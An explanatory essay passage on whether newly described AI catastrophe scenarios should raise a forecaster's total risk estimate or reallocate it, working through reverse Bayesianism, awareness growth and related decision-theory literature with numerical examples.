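# Whether newly described AI catastrophe scenarios raise the total risk or divide it differently

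## What a new scenario could change

Researchers have described many AI catastrophe scenarios, which are ways artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the main sources of danger into four groups: people who deliberately use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control. They wrote that their examples of deliberate misuse were limited to those they could foresee, and that AI might help someone create a dangerous technology nobody can yet imagine.

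When a new AI catastrophe scenario appears, a forecaster who has already estimated the total risk may raise the estimate because there is now one more known way for things to go wrong. Alternatively, the forecaster may leave the estimate unchanged, reasoning that it already included an allowance for undescribed scenarios, and move part of that allowance to the new one. The choice matters more as scenarios accumulate. A forecaster who starts at 10% and adds two percentage points for each of ten new scenarios ends at 30%, while one who only reallocates the existing risk stays at 10%.

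### Credences, lists and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about reasoning with possibilities one has not thought of, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist considering releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. If her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.9, her credence that it will not must be 0.1.

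Those two outcomes form a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Credences across a partition have to add up to 100%. A common argument for this assumes that someone who is 90% confident in a claim will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. Someone whose credences across a partition add up to 102% will therefore pay $1.02 for a full set of tickets. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose two cents whichever possibility is true.

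The standard rule for responding to new evidence is to condition on it, which means adopting the credences one previously held supposing the evidence were true. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI takeover a 5% chance. She also thinks a leading model has a 60% chance of failing a certain safety test if a takeover is coming, and a 20% chance if not. Her credence that the model will fail is then 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.22, of which 0.03 comes from cases where a takeover is coming. If the model fails, her credence in a takeover rises to 0.03 ÷ 0.22, or about 14%.

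This calculation works only because she already had a view on how the test might go. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a person can condition on something only if she was already considering it as a possibility. Their conservationist has no prior credence that the moth will itself become a pest and eat native plants, because she never thought of it. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a new possibility. It may divide a possibility she already considered into finer ones (refinement) or add one outside all those she considered (expansion). In both cases, the ordinary rule for evidence does not determine where the credence for the new possibility should come from.

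### Two forecasters hear the same news

Suppose two forecasters both define catastrophe as AI causing human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2100. The first gives 5% to AI takeover, 2% to people misusing AI, 3% to a catch-all for catastrophe by any unlisted route, and 90% to no catastrophe. Her total probability of catastrophe is 10%. The second has no catch-all and gives 5% to takeover, 2% to misuse and 93% to no catastrophe, so his total is 7%.

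These lists are partitions only if no catastrophe counts under two headings. Real routes overlap, since a terrorist might release an AI system that then takes over, but a forecaster can file each catastrophe under its main cause. Kauk (2026) did so in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which asked 241 language models for a probability of catastrophe and its most likely primary cause. He gave them the four groups from Hendrycks and colleagues, noted that the causes can interact, and told the models to pick exactly one, with no "other" option. This set-up is a real example of the second forecaster's kind of list, and a model whose explanation pointed to a fifth cause would still have had to choose one of the four. The models chose loss of control in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. These percentages count only first choices, so they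 do not show how any model would divide its probability among the causes.

Both forecasters now read about a route to catastrophe that neither had considered and that is distinct from the cases they had in mind. Each gives it 2%. Neither can simply add it to their list, because the list would then total 102%. They each have to take two percentage points from other items, and the table shows some ways to do this.

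| Forecaster and source of the two points | Takeover | Misuse | New scenario | Unlisted routes | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the news | 5% | 2% | – | 3% | 90% | 10% |
| First, taking from unlisted routes | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| First, taking from no catastrophe | 5% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 88% | 12% |
| Second, before the news | 5% | 2% | – | – | 93% | 7% |
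| Second, taking from no catastrophe | 5% | 2% | 2% | – | 91% | 9% |
| Second, taking from takeover | 3% | 2% | 2% | – | 93% | 7% |

The first forecaster could also take one point from each place, ending at 11%. The second has fewer options. He may decide that his takeover estimate already included the new route, though he hadn't pictured it, which leaves 3% for other forms of takeover. Otherwise he takes the points from "no catastrophe". If each forecaster makes the adjustment that seems most natural from the list, her total stays at 10% and his rises from 7% to 9%, even though they agree entirely about the new scenario.

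It is also unclear whether his 93% meant "no catastrophe" or only "neither takeover nor misuse". If he meant the second, the 93% included any chance he gave to other kinds of catastrophe, and 7% was the minimum for his total risk, not his estimate of it. People who estimate the routes to catastrophe they can name and treat the remainder as safety may not have decided which they mean.

Whichever row is right, the total risk of catastrophe and the credence in no catastrophe must add up to 100%. Moving credence from one route to catastrophe to another leaves the total unchanged. A new scenario can therefore raise the total only if the forecaster lowers her credence in no catastrophe.

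Her 2% for the new scenario is consistent with a total of either 10% or 12%, because her 3% catch-all is big enough to cover the whole amount. If she had given the scenario 4% while keeping takeover at 5% and misuse at 2%, the catch-all could have supplied at most three points, and her total would have had to rise by at least one. To choose between 10% and 12%, she has to decide what the catch-all stood for and whether she learned anything from the scenario's arrival besides its content.

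### Four meanings of "adds risk"

People who disagree about whether a new scenario adds risk may be answering different questions, because the phrase has at least four meanings.

It can mean that the world has become more dangerous. For that, something in the world has to change: a company drops a safeguard, say, or AI systems improve faster than the institutions that supervise them. Describing a danger does not usually create it. Steele and Stefánsson mention the early industrialists, who made their plans with no idea that a greenhouse effect could operate on a global scale. Burning coal had the same effect on the climate before scientists understood it as it did afterwards. (A scenario detailed enough for someone to copy would be an exception.)

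Forecasters expect the danger to depend on how fast AI develops. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The fivefold difference comes from assuming a different rate of progress, without adding any new catastrophe scenario.

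"Adds risk" can also mean that a person should raise their estimate of the total. This is a claim about belief, and it can be true even if the danger has not changed, because the earlier estimate may have been too low. The first forecaster's choice between 10% and 12% is a question about belief in this sense, as is most of the philosophical dispute about new scenarios.

Sometimes people mean only that one scenario now accounts for more of the total. If the first forecaster takes the new route's probability from her catch-all, the route, which had no entry of its own before, makes up a fifth of her total, which is still 10%. That may be an excellent reason to spend money on preventing it. But a scenario's share can grow without the scenario becoming more likely. Suppose good news about controlling AI systems leads her to cut takeover from 5% to 3% and move the two percentage points to "no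 catastrophe". Misuse stays at 2%, but its share of the total rises from 20% to 25% because the total has fallen to 8%.

Finally, the definition of catastrophe may have widened, which can raise the estimated risk even if experts' views stay the same. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the figures were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress.

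A widened definition is harder to spot when the change is smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Suppose a forecaster who has counted only extinction reads a scenario in which humans survive but permanently lose all influence over events. If she lists it as a catastrophe at 2%, the two points come out of "no catastrophe", where she had been counting such outcomes. Her revision looks the same as the one that takes the first forecaster to 12%. Yet she may have thought this outcome exactly as likely the day before, in which case she has only relabeled it. A forecaster can catch this by first settling the definition and the deadline, then working out what the old total would have been on those terms.

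### How far present totals differ

The example's totals of 10% and 7% differ by much less than actual forecasts do. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question was not limited to AI, so these figures are not strictly totals in the sense used here, although the rest of the survey was mainly about AI. The respondents had also already chosen to work on such risks, and such a group will tend to give high numbers.

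Other groups gave lower estimates. In November 2026, Kauk asked language models the same question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. That narrow range is weak evidence of agreement on the merits. Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and he thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written.

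Individual researchers have also given figures in public. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), reported an estimate of more than 10% from a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and gives the period as the next decade. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no stated time horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and the last depends on a condition.

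Even allowing for differences of wording, the spread is far larger than the two points at issue in the example. A respondent at 95% has five points left in "no catastrophe". If she moved two of them into her total for every new scenario she rated at 2%, she would have only one left for the third scenario. Raising the total by the full credence of each new scenario therefore cannot be the right policy for everyone, however many scenarios appear. Someone at 5% could apply the same policy to many more scenarios before running out of points, so she would need some other way to tell whether it was correct. An outsider could not judge from her published figure either, because neither the summit's question nor Kauk's covered how much of the answer stood for routes the respondent could not name.

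## Splitting an old possibility or adding one

Whether a new scenario should raise a forecaster's total depends partly on whether it refines the list she already had or expands it.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone thinking about tomorrow's weather considers that it may be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If it then occurs to her that the air may or may not be humid, each of the eight splits in two, a refinement that gives her sixteen. If she instead thinks of mist, and takes it to exclude the other four kinds of weather, the change is an expansion, which adds hot mist and cold mist and leaves the original eight as they were.

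Steele and Stefánsson treat each possibility as a combination of simple claims, such as "cold" and "rainy", and measure its length by the number of these claims that are true in it. By their definition, awareness grows by pure expansion if the number of possibilities rises and none of them gets longer, and by pure refinement if the number rises and at least some get longer. Extending "cold and rainy" to "cold, rainy and humid" is refinement because it raises the number of claims from two to three. "Cold and misty" still has only two, so adding it is expansion. One discovery can do both, as when someone thinks of mist and humidity at once.

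The second forecaster's list had takeover at 5%, misuse at 2% and no catastrophe at 93%. Suppose he reads that either one powerful AI system or many ordinary ones acting together could take over. Both are takeovers, so he refines an item he already had, and his 5% might become 3% for one system and 2% for many. Now suppose he reads about an accidental war in which two nuclear powers hand their early-warning systems to AI, each system misreads the other side's moves, and the resulting missile strikes kill everyone. No AI has seized power, and nobody has set out to do harm with one. If "no catastrophe" meant that AI causes no catastrophe of any kind, this war falls outside all three items, and he has to expand his list.

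The same war is a refinement for the first forecaster, because it falls under her 3% catch-all. The scenario alone therefore does not determine whether it is a refinement or an expansion. When a list includes a catch-all, a new scenario that would otherwise have expanded the list refines it instead. The philosopher Chloé de Canson has argued that a rational person would always keep a catch-all.

### Why conditioning cannot add a possibility

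The second forecaster cannot condition on the accidental war because he had no credence in it, and he cannot fix this by filling in the missing number afterwards. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes ordinary learning as shrinking the universe of possibilities. If the forecaster learned that no takeover will happen, he would delete takeover and scale up the other two possibilities, to about 2.1% for misuse and 97.9% for no catastrophe. Conditioning removes possibilities and shares out their credence among the rest, but it has no step that adds a new one.

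Because his three old items already add up to 100%, he might try adding the war at zero and raising it later. But conditioning can't raise it, because conditioning works by division, and zero divided by any positive number is still zero. Mahtani makes this point against a two-step defence of the ratio rule discussed below, arguing that if the second step gives the new possibility some credence, that step is not conditioning.

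Refinement is easier to handle than expansion. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) describes a patient who gives a credence of 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests rule out the second. He can't immediately condition on this, because he never had a credence in the second variant. But he can first split his 1/4 for C into 1/8 for each variant and then condition, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant. A is still twice as likely as B. The equal split was his choice, and a different split would have given different final figures. In an expansion there is no old possibility to split, so another rule is needed to determine where the new possibility's credence comes from.

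### Reverse Bayesianism

In a paper published in 2013, Karni and Vierø proposed that the ratios between old credences should stay the same when awareness grows. They named this rule reverse Bayesianism because it runs conditioning backwards. A person who rules out a possibility raises her credences in the remaining ones proportionally, and under this rule a person who discovers a new possibility lowers her credences in the old ones proportionally. If the second forecaster used the rule to add the accidental war and later learned that it was impossible, conditioning would return his credences to exactly 5%, 2% and 93%.

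Karni and Vierø's framework starts from the acts a person could take and their possible consequences. A state of the world specifies one consequence for every act. With two medicines, each of which may succeed or fail, there are four states. If doctors discover a third possible result, there are nine states, including the original four. This is an expansion. If someone invents a third medicine instead, there are eight states, because each of the original four splits in two according to whether the new medicine works. This is a refinement. Karni and Vierø give syphilis as an example of a new consequence for Europeans after Columbus. They treat the first artificial nuclear chain reaction as a new act, since people already knew about electricity and explosions.

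Human extinction is already a known possible consequence of AI, so in this framework a new route to it counts as a new consequence only if the forecaster lists each route separately, such as extinction by takeover and extinction by misuse. If he does this and considers only one act, letting AI development continue as he expects, each consequence corresponds to one state, and the accidental war adds a fourth state to his three. If he had listed only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", he would have the same two states before and after reading about the war, and he would have no reason under the rule to change anything.

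Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that at each stage a person picks the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible results weighted by her credence in each. They also assume that a discovery does not change how she ranks two acts that differ only in the old states. Suppose the second forecaster can have a ticket that pays $2 if there is a takeover or one that pays $5 if there is a catastrophe through misuse. Each is worth 10 cents to him, so he is indifferent. Neither pays anything in an accidental war, so learning about the war gives him no reason to start preferring one ticket. If he remains indifferent, he must still think a takeover two and a half times as likely as misuse. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of old items. (Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the tickets serve only to show the logic.)

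Steele and Stefánsson explain Bradley's related principle, rigid extension, as follows: supposing that one of the old possibilities is true, a person's new credences should equal her old ones. After an expansion, this has the same effect on the items of a list as the ratio rule. In the weather example, someone with a credence of 0.4 in cold rain and 0.1 in cold snow may lower both when she thinks of mist, but she must keep their ratio at four to one. After a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so supposing that one of them is true adds nothing, and the old credences stay the same. If she gave cold and cloudy weather a credence of 0.2, she keeps that credence after thinking of humidity and only has to divide it between the humid and dry versions.

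### What happens to the total

Suppose a forecaster's total is *p* and she expands her list to include a new catastrophe scenario, to which she gives credence *e*. The old possibilities used to share 100% and now share 1 − *e*. If their ratios are to stay the same, she must multiply each of them by 1 − *e*. The old routes to catastrophe, which together had *p*, now have (1 − *e*)*p*. Adding the new scenario gives

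new total = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*.

The total risk rises by *e*(1 − *p*), the new scenario's credence multiplied by the old credence in no catastrophe. This is less than *e* if the old total was above zero, because some of the new scenario's credence comes from the old routes to catastrophe.

For the second forecaster, *p* is 7% and *e* is 2%, so his new total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07, or 8.86%. The formula does not apply to the first forecaster, because she is only dividing her catch-all. Under Bradley's principle, the new scenario takes two of the catch-all's three percentage points, and everything else on her list stays the same.

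| Forecaster after the news | Takeover | Misuse | New scenario | Unlisted routes | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (refinement) | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Second (expansion) | 4.9% | 1.96% | 2% | – | 91.14% | 8.86% |

Although they followed the same principle, only his total rose, because he, unlike her, had not set aside any probability for unlisted routes. The difference does not mean that he found the scenario more alarming than she did.

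If his 93% had meant only "neither takeover nor misuse", he would instead split it into 2% for the accidental war and 91% for everything else. The minimum total risk implied by his numbers would rise from 7% to 9%, but he would have no reason to change his estimate of the total.

Reverse Bayesianism also keeps someone who starts at 95% from reaching 100%, which would eventually happen if she added each new scenario's full credence to her total. Under the ratio rule, the first 2% scenario raises her total only to 95.1%. The second forecaster's total would still rise substantially, to about 24% if he discovered ten such scenarios in succession, each outside his list and each given 2% on discovery. Every route to catastrophe that he discovers by expansion and gives any credence raises the total.

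### How much credence the new scenario gets

The rule does not determine *e*. If the second forecaster gave the accidental war 0.5%, his total would be 7.47%, and if he gave it 10%, his total would be 16.3%, with the old ratios kept in both cases. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of newly discovered events. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, since it specifies how to revise starting credences but not what those credences should be.

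The comparison is fair but of limited help to a forecaster. Someone who conditions on a test result chooses starting credences once, and the rule determines the rest, whereas someone who expands her list has to choose a new number each time. In the example, that number accounts for nearly all of the change in the total. The ratio rule only lowers the second forecaster's new total to 8.86%, from the 9% she would reach by taking both points from "no catastrophe". For refinement, Bradley's principle leaves the split open. The first forecaster can give the new scenario anything from nothing to the full 3%, and her total is 10% in every case.

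The rule also covers only the separate items on a list. The second forecaster's odds of catastrophe against no catastrophe do change, from 7:93 to 8.86:91.14, because the accidental war is a new way for a catastrophe to happen. Steele and Stefánsson, and separately Mahtani, have offered counterexamples to broader versions of the rule, and experimenters have tested whether people follow it.

A later version, also titled *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), allows a discovery to rule something out as well. In its example, an injured athlete thinks that a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month. He then discovers that the drug is addictive, which introduces the possibility that he never competes again and eliminates any chance of competing next month if he takes it. The old ratios hold only among the possibilities that remain, so adding a catastrophe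 scenario can leave the total risk unchanged if the discovery also rules one out. Suppose that what the second forecaster reads about the accidental war also convinces him that misuse could never cause a catastrophe. The war gets 2%, and takeover and no catastrophe share the other 98% in the ratio 5:93, so they stay at 5% and 93% and his total is still 7%.

### People who know their lists are incomplete

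In Karni and Vierø's first model, people always act as though their current list were complete, and they never come to expect another discovery, however often one surprises them. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) adds a consequence that means "none of the above". Two medicines that can each succeed or fail now produce nine states. The person can fully describe four of them, and in the other five at least one medicine has an effect she has not thought of. Her choices can reveal her credence in those five, because she can bet that something unforeseen will happen and settle the bet if it does. The model also gives the unknown a utility, which is low for someone who fears surprises and high for someone who welcomes them. That utility affects which medicine she takes but not how likely she thinks a surprise is.

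After a discovery, her credence in further surprises can fall, stay the same or rise. Karni and Vierø suggest that such credence fell as explorers mapped the Earth, since each discovery left less to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA raised it by opening up questions nobody had known to ask. In all these cases, the possibilities she could already describe keep their relative probabilities, but their total probability depends on how her credence in the "none of the above" item changes.

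This matters considerably for the first forecaster. If her 3% catch-all serves as "none of the above" and she gives the new scenario 2%, her total depends on how large the catch-all is afterwards.

| Catch-all after the news | Takeover | Misuse | New scenario | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.03% | 2.01% | 2% | 90.46% | 9.54% |
| 1% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| 3% | 4.90% | 1.96% | 2% | 88.14% | 11.86% |
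| 4% | 4.85% | 1.94% | 2% | 87.22% | 12.78% |

Her total stays at 10% only if the catch-all shrinks by exactly what the new scenario receives. Bradley's principle requires this because it treats the catch-all like any other item, but Karni and Vierø's later model does not require it. If she thinks as many unlisted routes remain as before, her total rises to 11.86%, but it falls if the discovery persuades her that she has found nearly all of them. The second forecaster's 8.86% is the special case in which the catch-all is zero before and after.

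Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, offers a way to put a number on expected surprises, using a formula from the statistics of discovering species. After *T* observations, of which *k* were of something new, the probability that the next one will also be new is

(*αk* + *θ*) ÷ (*T* + *θ*).

Here *θ* reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at first, and *α*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much past novelties lead her to expect more. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen ten birds of four species, and *θ* is 1. If *α* is 0.5, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 3/11, or 27%. If it does, the chance that the following bird belongs to another new species rises to 29%. If *α* is 0, the chance starts at 9% and falls to 8% whether or not the next bird is a new species. The formula also satisfies reverse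 Bayesianism, since seeing a new species leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged.

The formula assumes that each observation arises in a similar way, so the order in which new things appear carries no information. This is reasonable for birds at a feeder but less so for AI scenarios, because the technology changes while people are thinking about it and writers deliberately look for new dangers. The formula also gives the chance of meeting something new, not the chance that something new will cause a catastrophe.

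*Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) addresses a related limitation of the "none of the above" item, which lumps together every kind of surprise. Vierø points out that a person might expect good surprises from using AI in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. In her main example, someone deciding whether to be vaccinated against COVID-19 considers two known results, healthy and sick. There are nine states if the person adds a single unknown result, and sixteen if they distinguish an unknown benefit from an unknown harm. An outsider can verify that something unforeseen happened but not which kind of surprise the person had been expecting, so bets can reveal the person's credence in surprises as a whole but not how they divide it.

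The first forecaster's catch-all contains only harmful surprises. Any surprise that leaves humanity safe, including one that prevents a catastrophe she would otherwise have expected, is in her 90%. Two people could agree on a 20% chance that AI develops in a way nobody has yet described and still have very different estimates of the total risk, because one expects most of those developments to be harmless and the other does not.

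## Which odds should stay fixed

The second forecaster reached 8.86% by applying the ratio rule to the separate items on his list. He could have tried instead to preserve his original 7 to 93 odds of catastrophe to no catastrophe, which the rule changed. Mahtani has a counterexample about this choice.

### The singer in the shower

Mahtani describes a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, so she gives each a credence of 1/2. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also gives 1/2 to the claim that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to her that another tenant might live there.

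Suppose the guest applies the ratio rule to every claim she already had a credence in. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, so they must remain equal. But a singing tenant could now be Bob or the other tenant, so her credence in "a tenant is singing" is the sum of her credences in those two possibilities. That sum can equal her credence in "Bob is singing" only if she gives zero credence to the new possibility she has noticed, that the other tenant is singing.

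Limiting the rule to mutually exclusive claims does not help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so keeping their odds even leaves each with a probability of 1/2. "The landlord" and "Bob" are also mutually exclusive, so Bob must have a probability of 1/2 too, which again leaves the other tenant with 0.

The guest therefore has to give up one pair of odds. Mahtani thinks she should keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let "a tenant" become more likely than the landlord. If she gives the other tenant a probability of 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, and "a tenant" rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

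Mahtani's second example has the same structure but the opposite answer. Someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to the lion. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she kept heads and the lion equally likely, as the guest did with the landlord and Bob, and gave Stonehenge 0.2, her credence in tails would rise to 0.6. That is absurd, because a second tails design does not make a coin more likely to land tails. Heads and tails should stay at 1/2 each, and her credence in Stonehenge should come only from the lion's share.

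Both examples start with the same credences and logical relations, so a rule that uses only these cannot give the right answer in both. Mahtani suggests that the difference comes from the person's earlier attitude to the possibility they had not consciously considered. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the same cosy flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their conscious credences cannot explain why they react differently. Mahtani allows that radically new concepts may be an exception.

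### The same choice for the second forecaster

The second forecaster is in a similar position. Before he read about the accidental war, he thought any catastrophe had to be a takeover or misuse, so he gave "catastrophe" and "takeover or misuse" 7% each. If he now gives the war 2%, these two claims can't both keep their odds of 7 to 93 relative to no catastrophe.

If he follows the example of the flat, he preserves the odds between takeover, misuse and no catastrophe. If he follows the example of the coin, he keeps catastrophe at 7%, assigns two of those seven points to the war, and divides the other five between takeover and misuse in their old ratio of five to two. He might also have a special reason to keep one probability fixed. If his 5% for takeover came from a careful separate study, for example, he could keep it and lower his probabilities for misuse and no catastrophe to account for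 the war.

| What the second forecaster preserves | Takeover | Misuse | Accidental war | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds between all three old items | 4.9% | 1.96% | 2% | 91.14% | 8.86% |
| Odds of catastrophe to no catastrophe | 3.57% | 1.43% | 2% | 93% | 7% |
| His credence in takeover | 5% | 1.96% | 2% | 91.04% | 8.96% |

Each row keeps some of his old odds and changes others. Whether the war adds to his total depends on which odds he keeps, and the ratio rule does not determine which ones those are.

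The gap widens if he thinks the war is more likely. If he gives it 5%, preserving the odds between the old items gives a total of 11.65%. Preserving the odds of catastrophe keeps the total at 7%, which leaves only 2% for takeover and misuse together. He cannot give the war more than 7% without raising his total.

### Spreading credence evenly

A discovery may reasonably change old credences even if it only divides a known possibility. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, describes someone who wonders about her friend Jan's politics. She knows of liberals, centrists and conservatives, has no idea how common each is, and gives each 1/3. She then learns that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive. She might now give each of the four labels 1/4, as she would have if she had known all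 four from the start. Her credence that Jan is some kind of liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although under Bradley's principle a refinement should leave it unchanged.

One could object that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories and should share the original third. Pettigrew replies that a political label's level in a classification doesn't indicate how many people fit it. Political groups can benefit from having their position accepted as a main category, so a label's level partly reflects how well its group has succeeded in getting that acceptance.

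The same reasoning has large effects on AI forecasts. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over takeover, misuse and no catastrophe puts the total risk of catastrophe at 2/3. If she adds the accidental war and spreads her credence evenly again, the total rises to 3/4. With nine catastrophe scenarios it would be 90%. She could also have reached 3/4 without hearing of any new danger, by dividing takeover into takeovers by one system and takeovers by many. Dividing "no catastrophe" would lower her total. If she separated futures in which AI stays weak from futures in which people keep powerful AI under control, she would have three catastrophe scenarios and two safe outcomes, and her total would be 3/5.

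This is a poor way to estimate the risk. Pettigrew's example is plausible because the person knows nothing that would favour one label over another, but a forecaster knows more than that about AI. For a takeover to happen, AI systems must become powerful enough to seize control, act to do so, and overcome whatever people do to stop them, whereas "no catastrophe" covers every future in which nothing of this kind succeeds. The first forecaster has no reason to think these equally likely just because each is one item on her list. The second forecaster never assumed they were, and adding a fourth item gives him no reason to do so.

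Spreading probability evenly is safer within a single item. If the first forecaster has no reason to think one form of takeover is more likely than another, she might split her 5% evenly among them, and her total would still be 10%.

### Discoveries that bear on old possibilities

A discovery can also change the odds between old possibilities because it is relevant to them. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives three examples, one of which is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had not considered the theory. Becoming aware of it and later accepting it changed how confident physicists were that the measured speed of light is the same however fast the observer moves. This example involves more than awareness growth, because accepting a theory usually takes evidence as well.

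The second example is cleaner. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him. He has learned nothing more about what happened that evening, but he now thinks an affair is less likely relative to their simply being good friends.

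The third example is a refinement, in which someone is deciding whether to see a film that will be in French or German and will be either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. A defender of the ratio rule could say that she should have worked this out earlier and is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made the inference until she thought of language difficulty, which links her belief about the owner to her belief about thrillers.

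Another defence of the ratio rule treats each example as two events, first a growth in awareness that follows the rule and then a separate change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the change of mind.

Reading about the accidental war could similarly change the second forecaster's old estimates. He might realise that armies could hand important decisions to AI much sooner than he had assumed, which would make a takeover easier too. If he raises takeover to 6%, keeps misuse at 2% and gives the war 2%, his total is 10%, higher than in any row of the table. He might instead conclude that narrowly avoiding such a war would frighten governments into restricting AI. If he therefore cuts takeover to 2%, his total falls to 6%, even though he has added a scenario.

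Steele and Stefánsson argue that a discovery changes how a person understands her old claims. Once the filmgoer has thought of language difficulty, she understands "thriller" to cover both easy and difficult thrillers, and she connects it to beliefs she hadn't linked it with before. No clear boundary separates the credences that the discovery affects from those it doesn't, so they reject both the ratio rule and Bradley's principle as general requirements. The film example violates both, though Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an expansion can rationally violate Bradley's principle.

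Steele and Stefánsson still accept the ratio rule for pairs of claims that the discovery does not bear on. Mahtani objects that this restricted rule gives the wrong answer for the coin. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so it counts as irrelevant to the odds between them, and the restricted rule keeps the two equally likely. She acknowledges that they did not design their account for mixed cases like hers, in which a discovery refines one list and expands another.

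### Matching new claims to old ones

Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that Mahtani's examples show that a rule for credences needs an earlier step. In this step, which he calls awareness revision, a person works out which claims in her new picture correspond to which claims in her old one. Only after that does she assign credences, which he calls belief extension. Roussos reformulates the ratio rule so that it starts from the result of awareness revision, and in this form it can handle cases like Mahtani's.

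The second forecaster's total depends on what his old claim "catastrophe" corresponds to in his new picture. If it corresponds to "takeover or misuse", he should preserve those odds, and his total rises to 8.86%. If it corresponds to "catastrophe by any route", his total stays at 7%. Roussos leaves people to decide how to match their claims but proposes that they do so conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning the discovery has not disturbed. He describes the proposal as partial. The forecaster still has to decide what his old estimate referred to, but he can do so before assigning the war a probability.

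In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) model people who suspect they have missed something. Such a person cannot describe the missing claim, so the model represents it with a placeholder called a shadow proposition. When she makes a discovery, she rules out every case in which there was nothing left for her to discover and scales up the probabilities of the rest. She then replaces one of her placeholders with the new claim. If several would fit, she has to divide her credence among them, and the model does not specify how.

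Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that her list of routes to catastrophe is complete. She puts the total risk at 5% if the list is complete and 15% if it is not, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 7%. She then reads about the accidental war and learns that her list was incomplete. Under Halpern and Piermont's rule, her estimate of the total risk rises to 15%, whatever share of it she gives to the war.

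In their own example, someone who is fairly sure he understands a situation sees another person behave strangely and concludes that the other person is irrational. If he then becomes aware of a fact he had missed, he may start to suspect that the behaviour had a good reason, because he now knows his understanding was incomplete.

In a related model, Piermont found that the ratio rule holds exactly when the discovery rules nothing out. If the forecaster had already been certain that her list was incomplete, the war would eliminate none of the cases she was considering, and she would keep her old ratios. Halpern and Piermont's rule does not constrain how someone responds if he gave zero probability to having missed anything, as the second forecaster may have done.

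### What the arguments for conditioning imply

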